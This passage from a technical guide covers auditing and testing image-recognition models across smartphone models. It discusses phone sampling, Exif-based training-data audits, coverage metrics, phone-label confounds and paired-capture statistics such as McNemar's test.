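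A rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman makes this trade-off explicit. It sets the number of phones from each group, $n_g$, in proportion to the group's share times its spread:

$$n_g = 12 \times \frac{W_g\,\sigma_g}{\sum_h W_h\,\sigma_h}$$

Here $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between phones within the group, in percentage points. The team has to guess it before the test, as in the table. The recent cheap group has 13.0 × 7 = 91 out of a total of 371.6, so it gets 12 × 91/371.6 = 2.9 phones, which rounds to three. Recent iPhones get 1.3, which rounds to one. A team with earlier test results could replace the guesses with measurements.

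The two iPhone groups stay separate despite their low guessed spread because Marsden and colleagues' skin-cancer software often labelled the same lesion differently on an older and a newer iPhone. One recent iPhone is therefore probably not a good substitute for all the older ones.

One photograph in ten from country B will come from an older cheap Android, but the other two ways of choosing could easily have missed these phones. A list of the 12 most common models would probably contain many iPhones and few old Androids, because Apple sells a small number of models and each has a large share. Twelve random draws would have a $0.942^{12}$, or 49 per cent, chance of including no older cheap Android.

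Once the numbers are settled, the team draws phone models at random within each group, weighted by how many people own each one. It should buy each phone in a country where that model is common, since makers may tune colours differently by region. The older models will mostly be second-hand, and a scratched lens on one could worsen the results for its whole group. Each phone should also run the software version that most owners of that model have, which for an old phone may be several years behind.

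### What a remote device farm can test

A team may be able to afford twelve phones but want to check its app on a hundred. It can use a device farm, a service that lets developers run software remotely on phones the service keeps. Cidon and colleagues used Google's device farm, Firebase Test Lab, for the experiment that revealed the JPEG decoding mismatch on the Huawei and the Xiaomi. Their small app ran MobileNetV2 on stored pictures from Caltech101, a public collection of object photographs. They traced the mismatch by comparing MD5 hashes (digital fingerprints) of the decoded pictures from each phone.

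That experiment is a good template for a farm test. Every phone gets the same files, so any difference in output must arise after capture, in decoding, resizing or running the model. The team can also time the model and check that it fits in memory. A short program can list each phone's hardware level and camera extensions to help group the phones.

A device farm normally can't show how a phone photographs a real object, because the phone is in someone else's building and the team can't put a diseased leaf in front of it. The team can upload stored pictures instead, but these bypass the remote phone's white balance and tone mapping, and the largest losses in the controlled experiments came from colour and tone. Running the same file on a hundred phones still tests the model on only one camera's picture. The team can at least widen the test by uploading photographs from all 12 of its own phones.

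Some capture faults are visible whatever the camera points at. On the Google Issue Tracker, a developer reported corrupted pictures from a Samsung A24. Google's engineers guessed that the phone's camera software had set aside too little memory for the picture, but they had no A24 to test, so they asked the developer to send a damaged file and try a lower JPEG quality. A device farm with an A24 and a working camera might have caught that fault even with the lens facing a wall. But if a phone turned yellow leaves green, the file would still be valid, and someone would have to compare the photo with a real leaf to notice the error.

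## Auditing the training data for device coverage

Once a team has divided the installed base into phone groups, it can count its training pictures from each group. This requires only the image files and the records of how the team received them, so it costs far less than buying phones and photographing plants with them. A team that counts before running the cross-device test will also know where to look for failures.

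### Reading the phone from each file

Phones normally write Exif metadata into the pictures they save. The tag list for Exiv2, a software library that reads this metadata, defines Make as the manufacturer and Model as the model's name or number. A blank Make counts as unknown. Since Model can hold either a name or a number, one phone may appear in a dataset under several values. The team therefore needs a lookup table that maps each value to a phone model and then to a phone group.

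Other tags describe how the phone took the picture.

| Exif tag | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| Make, Model | Assigning the picture to a phone group |
| Software | Finding the system version, or an editing program that saved the file later |
| Exposure time, f-number, ISO speed | Estimating how bright the scene was |
| Focal length | Telling the wide lens from the zoom lens |
| Flash, white balance, digital zoom ratio, custom rendering | Spotting unusual capture modes |

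The Exif 3.0 standard, JEITA's *Exchangeable image file format for digital still cameras* (2024), gives guidance on reading several of these tags. It also sets support levels for them, so auditors shouldn't expect every phone to fill in every tag.

The exposure settings are useful because they let the team sort pictures by lighting without anyone looking at them. With $N$ for the f-number, $t$ for the exposure time in seconds and $S$ for the ISO speed, the usual brightness estimate is

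$$EV_{100} = \log_2\frac{N^2}{t} - \log_2\frac{S}{100}$$

Each extra unit means twice as much light. A leaf photographed outdoors at f/1.8, 1/2000 of a second and ISO 50 gives 13.7. The same leaf indoors in the evening, at f/1.8, 1/25 of a second and ISO 800, gives 3.3, which makes the second scene about 1,300 times dimmer. The estimate is good enough to distinguish a sunny garden from a kitchen at night, but it is rough, because phones that merge bursts may deliberately underexpose the frames, and a single exposure time describes a merged picture poorly.

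The team should run the audit on the original files, because training pipelines usually work on resized copies and many resizing programs drop the metadata. Exif metadata can also include where someone took the picture, and the JEITA standard has a section on tags that could identify people or organisations. The audit script should therefore copy only the tags it needs.

### Pictures with no recorded phone

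Many files will have no usable Make or Model tag. Ramos and colleagues collected their own Flickr photos partly because most image datasets don't include Exif tags. Messaging and social apps can also remove the tags. For *The Forchheim Image Database for Camera Identification in the Wild*, Hadwiger and Riess (2020) photographed 143 scenes with 27 phones and shared every picture through Facebook, Instagram, Telegram, Twitter and WhatsApp. The apps removed most of the metadata and changed the file names.

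The team should first count the pictures with no recorded phone model and compare them with the rest by label, site and date. If one clinic sends everything through WhatsApp, its phones will be missing from the device table even though its patients' pictures are in the training set. The team should keep "unknown" as a separate row. If it drops the unknowns, it is assuming that they come from the same mix of phones as the other pictures, which would be wrong for that clinic.

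Upload logs are the best way to fill the gaps. An app or website often records which phone sent a file, although that isn't always the phone that took the picture. If contributors still have their originals, the team can match the stripped copies to them. Hadwiger and Riess did this for their own database by shrinking each original to the size of the shared copy, cropping it where Instagram had cropped, and correlating the two. They labelled the very few ambiguous cases by hand.

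A *sensor fingerprint*, the faint fixed pattern that an individual sensor leaves in its pictures, can help identify which phone took a picture when the original file is gone. *Are Social Networks Watermarking Us or Are We (Unawarely) Watermarking Ourself?* (2020) tested this on pictures downloaded from 13 social networks, using 33 images per camera for training and 17 for testing. On every network, the fingerprint matched almost all of the 17 test images from each front camera to the right phone. The method identifies one handset among a few known ones, so it suits a clinic with three phones but can't determine the model of an unknown phone.

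For strangers' pictures, the remaining option is a camera-identification model, a classifier that guesses the phone model from the pixels. Its errors distort the counts for rare phones most. In a hypothetical set of 2,500 pictures with no recorded phone, 50 (2 per cent) come from older cheap Androids. If the classifier correctly labels 45 of these (90 per cent) but wrongly puts 5 per cent of the other 2,450 pictures in the same group, it will count about 168 pictures from older cheap Androids. That is more than three times the true number, and only 27 per cent of those labels will be right.

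A team that knows both error rates can correct the total. If $q$ is the share that the classifier reports, $a$ the rate at which it recognises the group and $b$ the rate at which it adds other phones by mistake, the true share is

$$p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

Here that is (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the correct value. The correction fixes the count but not the labels of individual pictures, so the team still can't tell which 45 are genuine.

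The error rates have to come from a test in which every phone photographs the same scenes and none of those scenes appear in the classifier's training data, as in Hadwiger and Riess's test. Otherwise the classifier can recognise a phone by its surroundings, such as its owner's living room, and its accuracy will look better than it is. Their classifiers chose among 25 phone models, so random guessing would be right 4 per cent of the time. A classifier of this kind always picks a model from its list, even when the picture comes from a phone that isn't on it. This is a problem for an audit because the phones missing from the list may well be the ones missing from the training data being audited.

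### Setting the counts beside the installed base

Suppose the garden plant app from the last example has 12,500 training pictures, and the team searches the upload logs and identifies the phone used for 10,000 of them. These training counts are invented, like the shares.

| Group | Expected photographs | Training pictures | Training share | Training share ÷ expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent iPhone | 20.0% | 5,200 | 52.0% | 2.60 |
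| Older iPhone | 14.0% | 1,100 | 11.0% | 0.79 |
| Recent high-end Android | 11.0% | 2,300 | 23.0% | 2.09 |
| Recent mid-range Android, chip maker X | 15.2% | 900 | 9.0% | 0.59 |
| Recent mid-range Android, chip maker Y | 12.8% | 140 | 1.4% | 0.11 |
| Recent cheap Android | 13.0% | 60 | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| Older high-end or mid-range Android | 8.2% | 300 | 3.0% | 0.37 |
| Older cheap Android | 5.8% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.00 |
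| Unknown | – | 2,500 | – | – |

The count of zero for the last group, older cheap Androids, covers only pictures whose phone is known. Some of the 2,500 pictures from unknown phones could belong to this group, so its true count is between 0 and 2,500.

A single figure for coverage is the share of users whose phone group has at least $m$ training pictures. With $W_g$ for a group's share of the expected photographs and $n_g$ for its number of training pictures,

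$$V(m) = \sum_g W_g\,\mathbf{1}[\,n_g \ge m\,]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the group reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. The answer depends heavily on $m$. Here it is 94.2 per cent for a threshold of 50 pictures, 81.2 per cent for 100, 68.4 per cent for 200 and 45.0 per cent for 1,000. No research establishes the right threshold for phones, so a team should publish several values, or at least choose one before it sees the counts.

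Passing the threshold also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on a device. When Kim and colleagues trained on a mix of devices, accuracy was lowest on the Galaxy S22, even though it had the third-largest share of the training data.

Picture counts can also make a dataset look more varied than it is. The 60 pictures from recent cheap Androids might all come from one volunteer who photographed a single rose bush, so the audit should count handsets, photographers and sessions too. Ramos and colleagues limited each Flickr user to ten photos a month to stop a few prolific photographers from dominating the collection. The team should also repeat the calculation for individual phone models, since all the pictures in a large group can come from one model.

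### The effective number of phones

A dataset from five phones sounds varied, but it isn't if one of them took most of the pictures. The *effective number of phones* allows for this. With $p_i$ for phone $i$'s share of the training pictures,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The sum of the squared shares is the chance that two pictures drawn at random, with replacement, come from the same phone. If $N$ phones each took the same number of pictures, the sum is $1/N$ and the effective number of phones is $N$. For shares of 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 per cent, the sum is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 = 0.415, so the effective number is 1/0.415, or about 2.4.

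Kim and colleagues' nine phones, in the proportions they took from market shares, amount to about 4.1 effective phones. Real users are also concentrated on a few phones, so this isn't a fault in the dataset. The number is useful when compared with the same figure for the installed base. In the plant app, the training pictures amount to 2.9 effective phone groups and the expected photographs to 7.2, so the training set is much more concentrated than the users are.

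The effective number doesn't reflect which phones are in the data. Five equally common flagships would score 5, and so would five equally common phones spread across every price tier. The number is therefore useful alongside the device table but a poor replacement for it.

### Combinations of phone, lighting and class

A dataset can contain plenty of pictures from cheap phones and plenty taken at night, but none from a cheap phone at night. Software testers have long had a way to count such gaps, because many bugs appear only when two or three settings coincide. In *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (2021), Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) illustrate it with a system of four on-off settings. The settings form six pairs, each with four possible combinations of values, for a total of 24. A set of tests that includes 19 of these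 combinations has a coverage of 19/24, or 79 per cent. Engineers relied on judgement to write nearly 7,500 tests for spacecraft software, but when the NIST researchers measured the set, it did not cover every pair of values.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), a group from Virginia Tech and NIST, adapted the idea to compare machine-learning datasets. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give the basic formula as

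$$CC^t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|\mathcal{U}^t|}$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $t$ is the number of factors considered together, $D^t$ is the set of $t$-way combinations that appear in the data, and $\mathcal{U}^t$ is the set of all valid $t$-way combinations. The valid set excludes combinations that can't occur, such as a flash picture from a phone without a flash.

The choice of $t$ matters, as four invented photographs can show.

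| Photograph | Phone | Light | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Day | Healthy |
| 2 | A | Night | Diseased |
| 3 | B | Day | Diseased |
| 4 | B | Night | Healthy |

The photos include each phone with each light, each phone with each kind of leaf, and each light with each kind of leaf, so they cover all 12 pairs. But they cover only 4 of the 8 triples, and none shows a diseased leaf photographed at night with phone B.

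For the plant app, eight phone groups, three levels of light and ten plants make 134 pairs and 240 triples. The data has no older cheap Androids, which leaves 13 of the pairs and 30 of the triples empty. Pair coverage could still be as high as 90 per cent with a whole phone group missing, so the team should publish the list of empty combinations with the percentage.

To compare the training set with pictures from a pilot, a team can use a second measure from Cody and colleagues. With $P^t$ for the set of combinations in the pilot pictures and $D^t$ again for those in the training set, it amounts to

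$$M^t = 1 - \frac{|P^t \cap D^t|}{|P^t|}$$

This is the share of the pilot's combinations that never occur in training. Zero means the training set contains them all, and 1 means it contains none.

### How well coverage predicts accuracy

Cody and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape has a closed loop, how much ink it has, and its region on a map of image appearance that a second network had learned. They counted an image as uncovered if any pair of its factor values was absent from the training data.

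| Rotation | Test pairs absent from training | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 9% | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, which supports looking for missing combinations. But accuracy on covered images also fell, from 96 to 21 per cent, so having all of an image's pairs in the training data did not protect against the rotation. The share of test pairs absent from the training data barely changed between 15 and 90 degrees, so it would not have shown how large the loss was. Cody and colleagues found that the reverse measure, the share of training pairs absent from the test images, did rise steadily as accuracy fell.

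The result also depended on the choice of factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the map region, the relation between coverage and error disappeared, because loops and ink hardly change when a digit is rotated. Similarly, in a phone audit, if two phones differ mainly in sharpening and no factor measures sharpness, coverage can be perfect even though the pictures differ. A team can reduce this risk by adding factors measured from the pixels, such as sharpness, noise or colour cast.

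One picture per combination may not be enough. A bug in ordinary software usually appears every time its triggering combination occurs, so a single test can find it. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that a learned model depends on how often a combination appears in its training data. They varied the balance of combinations in one open dataset and trained several classical algorithms on it. Imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data didn't always remove the effect. The study was a small pilot without phones or deep networks, but it is a reason to record how many pictures each combination has, not just whether it has any.

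A larger dataset can also transfer worse than a smaller one. Slides from a workshop at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describe models that detect aeroplanes in images of California. A model trained on 21,151 images from the south of the state performed worse on images from the north, while a model trained on 10,849 northern images lost no performance in the south. The slides present differences in combinations as a possible explanation.

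Collecting pictures only for the empty combinations may not close a coverage gap. Cody and colleagues tested a similar approach when they retrained their upright-digit network on rotated digits. Using only uncovered images brought no improvement, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. Sampling more broadly from the regions that contained uncovered images did help. For phones, this suggests collecting an ordinary range of pictures from a missing group instead of one picture for each empty combination.

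A coverage audit can prove that the training data has no pictures from a particular phone, at least among pictures whose phone is known, but it can't prove that the model works on the phones that are included. A missing phone doesn't prove failure either, since Kim and colleagues found that results on some older phones were no worse when those phones were left out of training.

### When the phone gives away the label

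The next step is to cross-tabulate the phone with the label. Suppose an app is trained on 2,000 photographs to recognise a skin infection. One clinic supplied most of the infected cases, and its staff took all their pictures with a single phone.

| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's phone | 900 | 100 |
| All other phones | 100 | 900 |

A model could reach 90 per cent accuracy on these pictures by recognising the clinic's phone and ignoring the skin. A random split into training and test pictures wouldn't expose this, because the test pictures have the same pattern. Suppose the app is then released to the public, where nobody owns that phone and 10 per cent of users have the infection. The model would label everyone healthy, so it would still be right 90 per cent of the time while missing every infection.

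To measure the danger, the team can predict the label from the phone alone. If $n_{d,y}$ is the number of pictures from phone $d$ with label $y$, and $n$ is the total, the best such guess is right for a share

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_d \max_y n_{d,y}$$

of the pictures. Here that is (900 + 900)/2,000 = 90 per cent, against 50 per cent for someone who doesn't know the phone. With many rare phones the formula exaggerates, since a phone with only one picture is always "right". The team should then work out each phone's usual label on half the pictures and score the guesses on the other half.

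NIST's tools can search for such links among combinations of factors. Kuhn and colleagues call a combination *distinguishing* for a class if it occurs more than $T$ times as often in that class as outside it, where the analyst chooses $T$. The clinic's phone occurs nine times as often among infected cases, so it is distinguishing for any $T$ below 9. The researchers warn that a dataset often has fewer observations than possible combinations, and some links will arise by chance. In a second paper, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) developed the comparison of counts into a separate method, *combination frequency differencing*. *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* (Badorf, Durso and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for building datasets and validating models.

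The same cross-tabulation should include the site. If a clinic used only one phone model and no other site used that model, no analysis of the data can separate the phone's effect from the clinic's. The cervical screening study had a version of this problem, because every Galaxy J8 picture came from the new collection.

Balancing the labels on each device removes the shortcut in the table, but a model may still find others. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues made COVID-19 cases half of the X-rays in each training set. They trained one model on 300 Fujifilm images from the first hospital and another on 202 Fujifilm and 98 General Electric images. On Fujifilm images from the first hospital, the mixed model's AUROC was 8 points lower than the Fujifilm model's. Heatmaps showed that areas outside the lungs influenced the mixed model's answers, which the researchers take as a sign of false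 cues. But only 101 of the mixed model's training images came from the first hospital, which may account for some of the loss. The gap was 5 points when the researchers compared the mixed model with a Fujifilm model trained on 150 images from each hospital.

### Predicting the phone from the features

A cross-tabulation shows that a model could use the phone. To find out whether the model's features contain information about the phone, the team can try to predict one from the other:

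1. Run the trained model on pictures from several phones and save the feature vector for each picture.
2. Take an equal number of pictures from each phone, and keep each photographer and scene on one side of the split between training and test.
3. Train a linear classifier to name the phone from the vector.
4. Compare its accuracy on the test pictures with guessing, which is 1 in 8 for eight phones.

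Paired captures are best for testing whether images reveal which phone took them, because the subject matter can't then identify the phone. Without them, the team can mask the middle of each picture, as Ramos and colleagues did in their study of camera traces. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues used a check that needs no training. They grouped X-rays with an algorithm by the similarity of their features, and found that the features depended substantially on the machine that took the image.

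If the classifier beats guessing, the features contain a trace of the phone. Whether the trace does harm depends on what the model does with it. Suppose that the model's last step multiplies a feature vector $\mathbf{z}$ by weights $\mathbf{w}$ to get a score, and that changing the phone adds $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the features:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{z}+\boldsymbol{\delta}) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

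The phone changes the score only through the last term. For example, if the model uses two features, leaf shape and colour tint, and a phone adds 3 to the tint, then $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (0, 3)$. A classifier could easily identify that phone, but a disease model with weights of (1, 0) gives tint no weight, so its score stays the same. If most diseased leaves in the training set came from that phone, training might produce weights of (0.6, 0.4), and the phone would then add 1.2 to the score of every leaf it photographs, healthy or not.

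Ramos and colleagues' results fit this account. A linear classifier using features from some caption-trained encoders could identify which of six JPEG compression levels a picture had with more than 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for random guessing. Yet compression had a large effect on object recognition only when its level was correlated with the label, not when the researchers assigned levels at random. Interpreting the feature test therefore requires the table of phones against labels.

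A classifier that does no better than guessing is reassuring but not conclusive. A linear classifier may miss a trace that a more flexible one would find, and the result applies only to the phones tested.

### Phones and the people who own them

The team should also cross-tabulate phones with groups of users, because a model that is less accurate on one phone can be less accurate for the groups who tend to own it. Suppose that a model is 92 per cent accurate on phone A and 80 per cent on phone B, whoever is holding it. If 80 per cent of richer users and 30 per cent of poorer users own phone A, and the rest own phone B, accuracy is 0.8 × 92 + 0.2 × 80 = 89.6 per cent for the richer group and 0.3 × 92 + 0.7 × 80 = 83.6 per cent for the poorer group, a six-point gap due entirely to the phones.

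How often this happens with *income* is unknown. People with less money presumably own cheaper and older phones on average, but a search found no study that traced the link from income to phone to model accuracy. The losses Kim and colleagues measured were only slightly larger between price tiers than within them, so a low price alone doesn't imply low accuracy. A team that wants to know this about its own users will have to record their income or a rough proxy for it.

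*Region* can matter because people in different countries own different phones, and because makers may tune the same phone differently for each market, as Delbracio and colleagues describe. The Model tag may not reveal these tuning differences unless the maker uses a separate model number for each region. The audit should therefore record the country of capture as its own factor.

*Skin tone* has the best evidence, though it concerns how pictures look to people, not how models classify them. *How biases in technology could affect image quality and user satisfaction* describes a test in which the camera-testing company DXOMARK photographed 405 scenes in Paris and had 123 people judge the results. Pictures of people with darker skin consistently got lower satisfaction scores, whatever the skin tone of the person judging. The phones also differed. One made olive skin reddish, another made it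 yellowish, and one sharply raised the exposure of the whole picture when the subject had darker skin.

An app that judges redness or pigmentation would encounter these differences. DXOMARK, which sells testing services, ran no vision model on the pictures, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy an app would lose. But it does suggest that a phone's effect depends on skin tone, because a phone that renders light skin well may render dark skin badly.

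Models can also fail on darker skin for reasons unrelated to phones. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper from the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial gender classifiers were wrong for 20.8 to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while two of them were wrong for at most 0.3 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A model could have acceptable average results for each phone and each skin tone but still do badly on one combination of the two. The audit should therefore count the pictures for each combination of phone group and skin tone, and the model should be tested on any combination that has none. Recording skin tone or income also brings legal duties.

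### Recording the devices for the next team

A team that downloads someone else's dataset depends on its documentation to learn which phones captured the data, and current practice gives little assurance that the documentation will list them. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 dataset papers against 30 fields from Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing machine-learning datasets. A paper could fill most of these fields without listing any phones. The average paper had the information for 64 per cent of the fields. More than 99 per cent of papers gave the dataset's name, description and creator, and over 90 per cent discussed its limitations. Fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection or explained what data was missing, both of which a device audit needs.

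*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) argues that dataset repositories can require donors to supply specialised metadata for the type of data, such as medical images or images of people. Repositories could use this metadata to record which devices captured the images. The paper adds that donors are partly responsible for accuracy, since a repository can require an answer but has trouble checking it.

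A team can publish the device table for its own dataset, including the "unknown" row, along with the date range for each phone group and the method it used to recover missing records, with that method's error rate. It should also keep the make, model and software version in a separate file, linked to each picture by an identifier, so that the record of which phones took the pictures survives if a later resize or export strips the Exif metadata.

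## Running a cross-device test and reading the result

An audit shows which phones are missing from the training data, but the team needs photographs from those phones to measure how their absence affects the model's performance. The team can test this in two ways. In paired capture, every test phone photographs the same objects, which shows whether the finished model gives the same answers on those phones. In a leave-one-device-out test, the team retrains the model without one phone's pictures and then tests it on them. This estimates how a model trained the same way would do on a phone missing from its training data, such as one released next year.

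### Leaving a phone out

A leave-one-device-out test can use pictures the team already has, but it requires an extra training run for every phone. The team has to split the pictures by phone, not at random. *VeriCam* (2026), which uses images from 612 devices, compares the two kinds of split. In one, all 612 devices supply training, validation and test images. In the other, 368 devices supply the training images, 122 others the validation images and the remaining 122 the test images. Only the second split measures performance on unknown devices. *Interpretable Face Contrast Modeling for Smartphone Portrait Rendering* (2026) also splits its photographs of mannequins by phone, because otherwise each phone's processing would leave the same signature in the training and validation pictures and inflate the results.

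The test pictures should come from a held-out phone and show objects that appear in no training picture. If two phones photographed the same leaf and the team holds out only one of them, the leaf is still in the training set. The test can also be too easy if the training set includes a phone very similar to the held-out one, so the team should run a second version that holds out a whole group of similar phones.

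Leaving out a phone that supplied a third of the pictures also shrinks the training set by a third, which could lower accuracy on any phone. To account for this, the team can compare the result with a model trained on all the phones but on the same reduced number of pictures. It should also train each version several times, because chance variation between runs could produce a rise like the one Kim and colleagues saw on some older phones.

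For the plant app, this test would not directly measure how well the model works on older cheap Androids, because the team has no pictures that it knows came from one. The team would have to take some with those phones.

### Setting up a paired test

Paired capture takes more work because every picture is new. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the model, its thresholds and the list of phones, and write down what result would count as a failure.
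2. Fix the object, background, lamp and distance, and block out daylight.
3. Draw a new random order of phones for each object.
4. Take at least two shots with each phone, and take the phone off its mount and put it back between them.
5. Take every picture through the release app's own capture screen, and let the app decode, crop and resize it as it will for users.
6. Save the original file, the pixels that entered the model and the model's scores, as well as its final answer.

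The random order matters because objects and lamps change during the test. A cut leaf wilts, and the line on a lateral flow test (a paper strip like those in home COVID-19 kits) can darken for several minutes. If phone A always shoots first, phone B gets the darker line and may look like the better phone. Phones side by side on a mount also photograph the object from slightly different positions, so the team should rotate them through the positions.

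Cidon and colleagues automated much of this for their five phones. They fixed the phones to a mount and wrote an Android app and an iPhone app. Each app signaled a server to put a picture on the screen, then photographed it. They repeated the sequence from five angles.

The second shot in step 4 gives a baseline, without which the team would blame ordinary variation between shots on the phones. Let $D_{AB}$ be the share of objects on which one shot from phone A and one from phone B disagree about being right, and let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the same share for two shots from a single phone. If $p_A(x)$ is the chance that the model is right about object $x$ from a shot with phone A, and the shots vary independently, then on average

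$$D_{AB} - \frac{D_{AA}+D_{BB}}{2} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\bigl(p_A(x)-p_B(x)\bigr)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero only if the two phones have the same chance of a right answer on every object. Suppose the phones disagree on 12 per cent of objects, while repeat shots disagree on 6 per cent for phone A and 4 per cent for phone B. Ordinary variation between shots accounts for 5 of the 12 points, the average of 6 and 4, and differences between the phones account for the other 7. If repeat shots also disagreed on 12 per cent, there would be no sign that the phones differed.

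The test has to measure cross-phone and same-phone differences the same way, by comparing two pictures in each case. Cidon and colleagues' same-phone figure seems to compare shots from different angles, so it includes the effect of angle as well as the variation between repeat shots.

A mount isolates the effect of the phone, but users hold their phones. A second, smaller round with several people holding the phones would show whether a difference found on the mount still matters with shaky hands and bad framing.

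### Screens, prints and real objects

The team also has to choose what to photograph.

| Target | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Thousands of labelled pictures with no handling | Gives off its own light; flat; can produce moiré |
| Print | Reflects the room's light, as most objects do | Flat; colours come from a few inks |
| Real object | Closest to what users will photograph | Slow to handle; may change; needs a reliable label |

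Two collections from Seoul National University and its partners allow a rough comparison of screens and prints. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes ImageNet-ES, which contains 202,000 photos of 2,000 ImageNet pictures displayed on a large television, taken at many camera settings. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photos of the 1,000 pictures from the first collection's test set, printed on A4 plastic banners. Both collections used the same Canon EOS RP, a mirrorless camera.

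The figures below are average accuracies for 12 classifiers, which scored 90.7 per cent on the original files.

| Camera settings | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Average of 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |

Accuracy was much lower on the prints than on the screen. Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting on the screen but better on the prints, so a team that tested only on a screen could draw the wrong conclusion about its app's exposure setting. Lighting must account for some of the accuracy gap between screen and prints, because the researchers photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, and the prints under six lamp settings that varied in brightness and direction.

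Real objects bring their own problems, as a test with cloudy water shows. In *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer*, Olivares, Castillo and colleagues (2026) mixed powdered milk into water and measured each sample with a turbidimeter, which reports cloudiness in nephelometric turbidity units (NTU). They then poured the sample into a 3D-printed box with a ring of LEDs, waited about two minutes for the liquid to settle, and photographed a high-contrast target beneath the surface. They trained a model on Samsung Galaxy A52 photos of 162 samples and tested it, without retraining, on Huawei P60 Pro photos of 103 samples that they had photographed with both phones.

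Below 10 NTU, the model's errors on the Huawei and the Samsung were comparable. Above that, the model underestimated cloudiness on the Huawei, and by more as the water got cloudier. A single average error would have hidden this pattern, so a team whose model returns a number should report errors separately for low, middle and high values. The result is also direct evidence that measurements can shift between phones.

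The two phones' pictures were not equivalent, even though both sets were taken in the same box under the same lamp. Part of the difference may come from settings. The Samsung used manual exposure and white balance, with every shot at ISO 50 and 1/60 of a second, while the Huawei used automatic exposure, according to its image files. The test therefore compares the two phones as the researchers set them up, and matching the settings might have reduced the error.

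Olivares and colleagues also checked repeatability by refilling the container nine times at one low level of cloudiness. Refilling captures variation from the whole procedure, including pouring and settling, which two quick shots of the same fill would miss.

For the plant app, a sensible compromise would be to test all 12 phones on prints of many species, then repeat the test with a few hundred real leaves. If the results differ, those from real leaves are the better guide to how well the app will work for users.

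### Two phones and 1,000 objects

Suppose a team photographs each of 1,000 objects with two phones. The model correctly identifies 900 objects from phone A's pictures and 880 from phone B's.

| | Right on B | Wrong on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on A | 830 | 70 | 900 |
| Wrong on A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 880 | 120 | 1,000 |

The accuracy gap is 2 points, but instability, the measure Cidon and colleagues introduced, is (70 + 50)/1,000 = 12 per cent.

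To judge whether the gap could be chance, the team can ignore the 880 objects on which the phones agree. If neither phone were better, each of the 120 disagreements would be equally likely to favour A or B, like the toss of a coin. *McNemar's test* measures how far the split is from even. With $b$ objects right only on A and $c$ right only on B, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(70-50)^2}{70+50} = 3.33$$

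A value at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the phones were equally good ($p \approx 0.07$). The usual threshold for significance is 5 per cent, which corresponds to a value of 3.84, so the test doesn't establish that phone A is better.

Pairing makes the comparison more precise. The standard error of the 2-point gap is about 1.1 points, but it would be about 1.4 points if each phone had photographed a different set of 1,000 objects. The team would then need roughly 1,640 objects per phone to match the paired test's precision.

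McNemar's test compares $b$ with $c$ but doesn't account for the number of disagreements relative to the number of objects. With 20 objects right only on A and none right only on B, the gap would still be 2 points, but the statistic would be 20, which is very strong evidence of a difference between the phones. With 60 each way, the statistic would be zero, although the model would still be right on only one of the two phones for about one object in eight. A team should publish the whole table, or at least the gap and the instability along with the p value.

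A test of 12 phones has 66 pairs. If all the phones were equally good and the team ran McNemar's test on every pair at the 5 per cent level, it would expect about three false alarms. It is better to start with a single test for any difference among the phones.

A *permutation test* does this with few assumptions. Suppose that phones A, B and C each photographed the same leaf, and the model was right on the photos from A and B but wrong on the one from C. If the phone makes no difference, the wrong answer could just as well have come from A or B. The computer shuffles the phone names among the pictures of each leaf, recalculates each phone's accuracy and records how much the accuracies differ, repeating this thousands of times. The p value is the share of shuffles in which the accuracies differ at least as much as they did in the real data.

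### Nine phones and a lateral flow test

The most relevant published example is *An AI-powered smartphone application for universal and standardized reading and interpretation* (Bermejo-Peláez, Darias and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers tested a model that reads lateral flow tests for malaria, COVID-19, Chagas disease and cryptococcosis, a fungal infection. Their affiliations include Spotlab, the Madrid company that makes the app. Changing phones might make the model's readings less accurate because they depend on colour.

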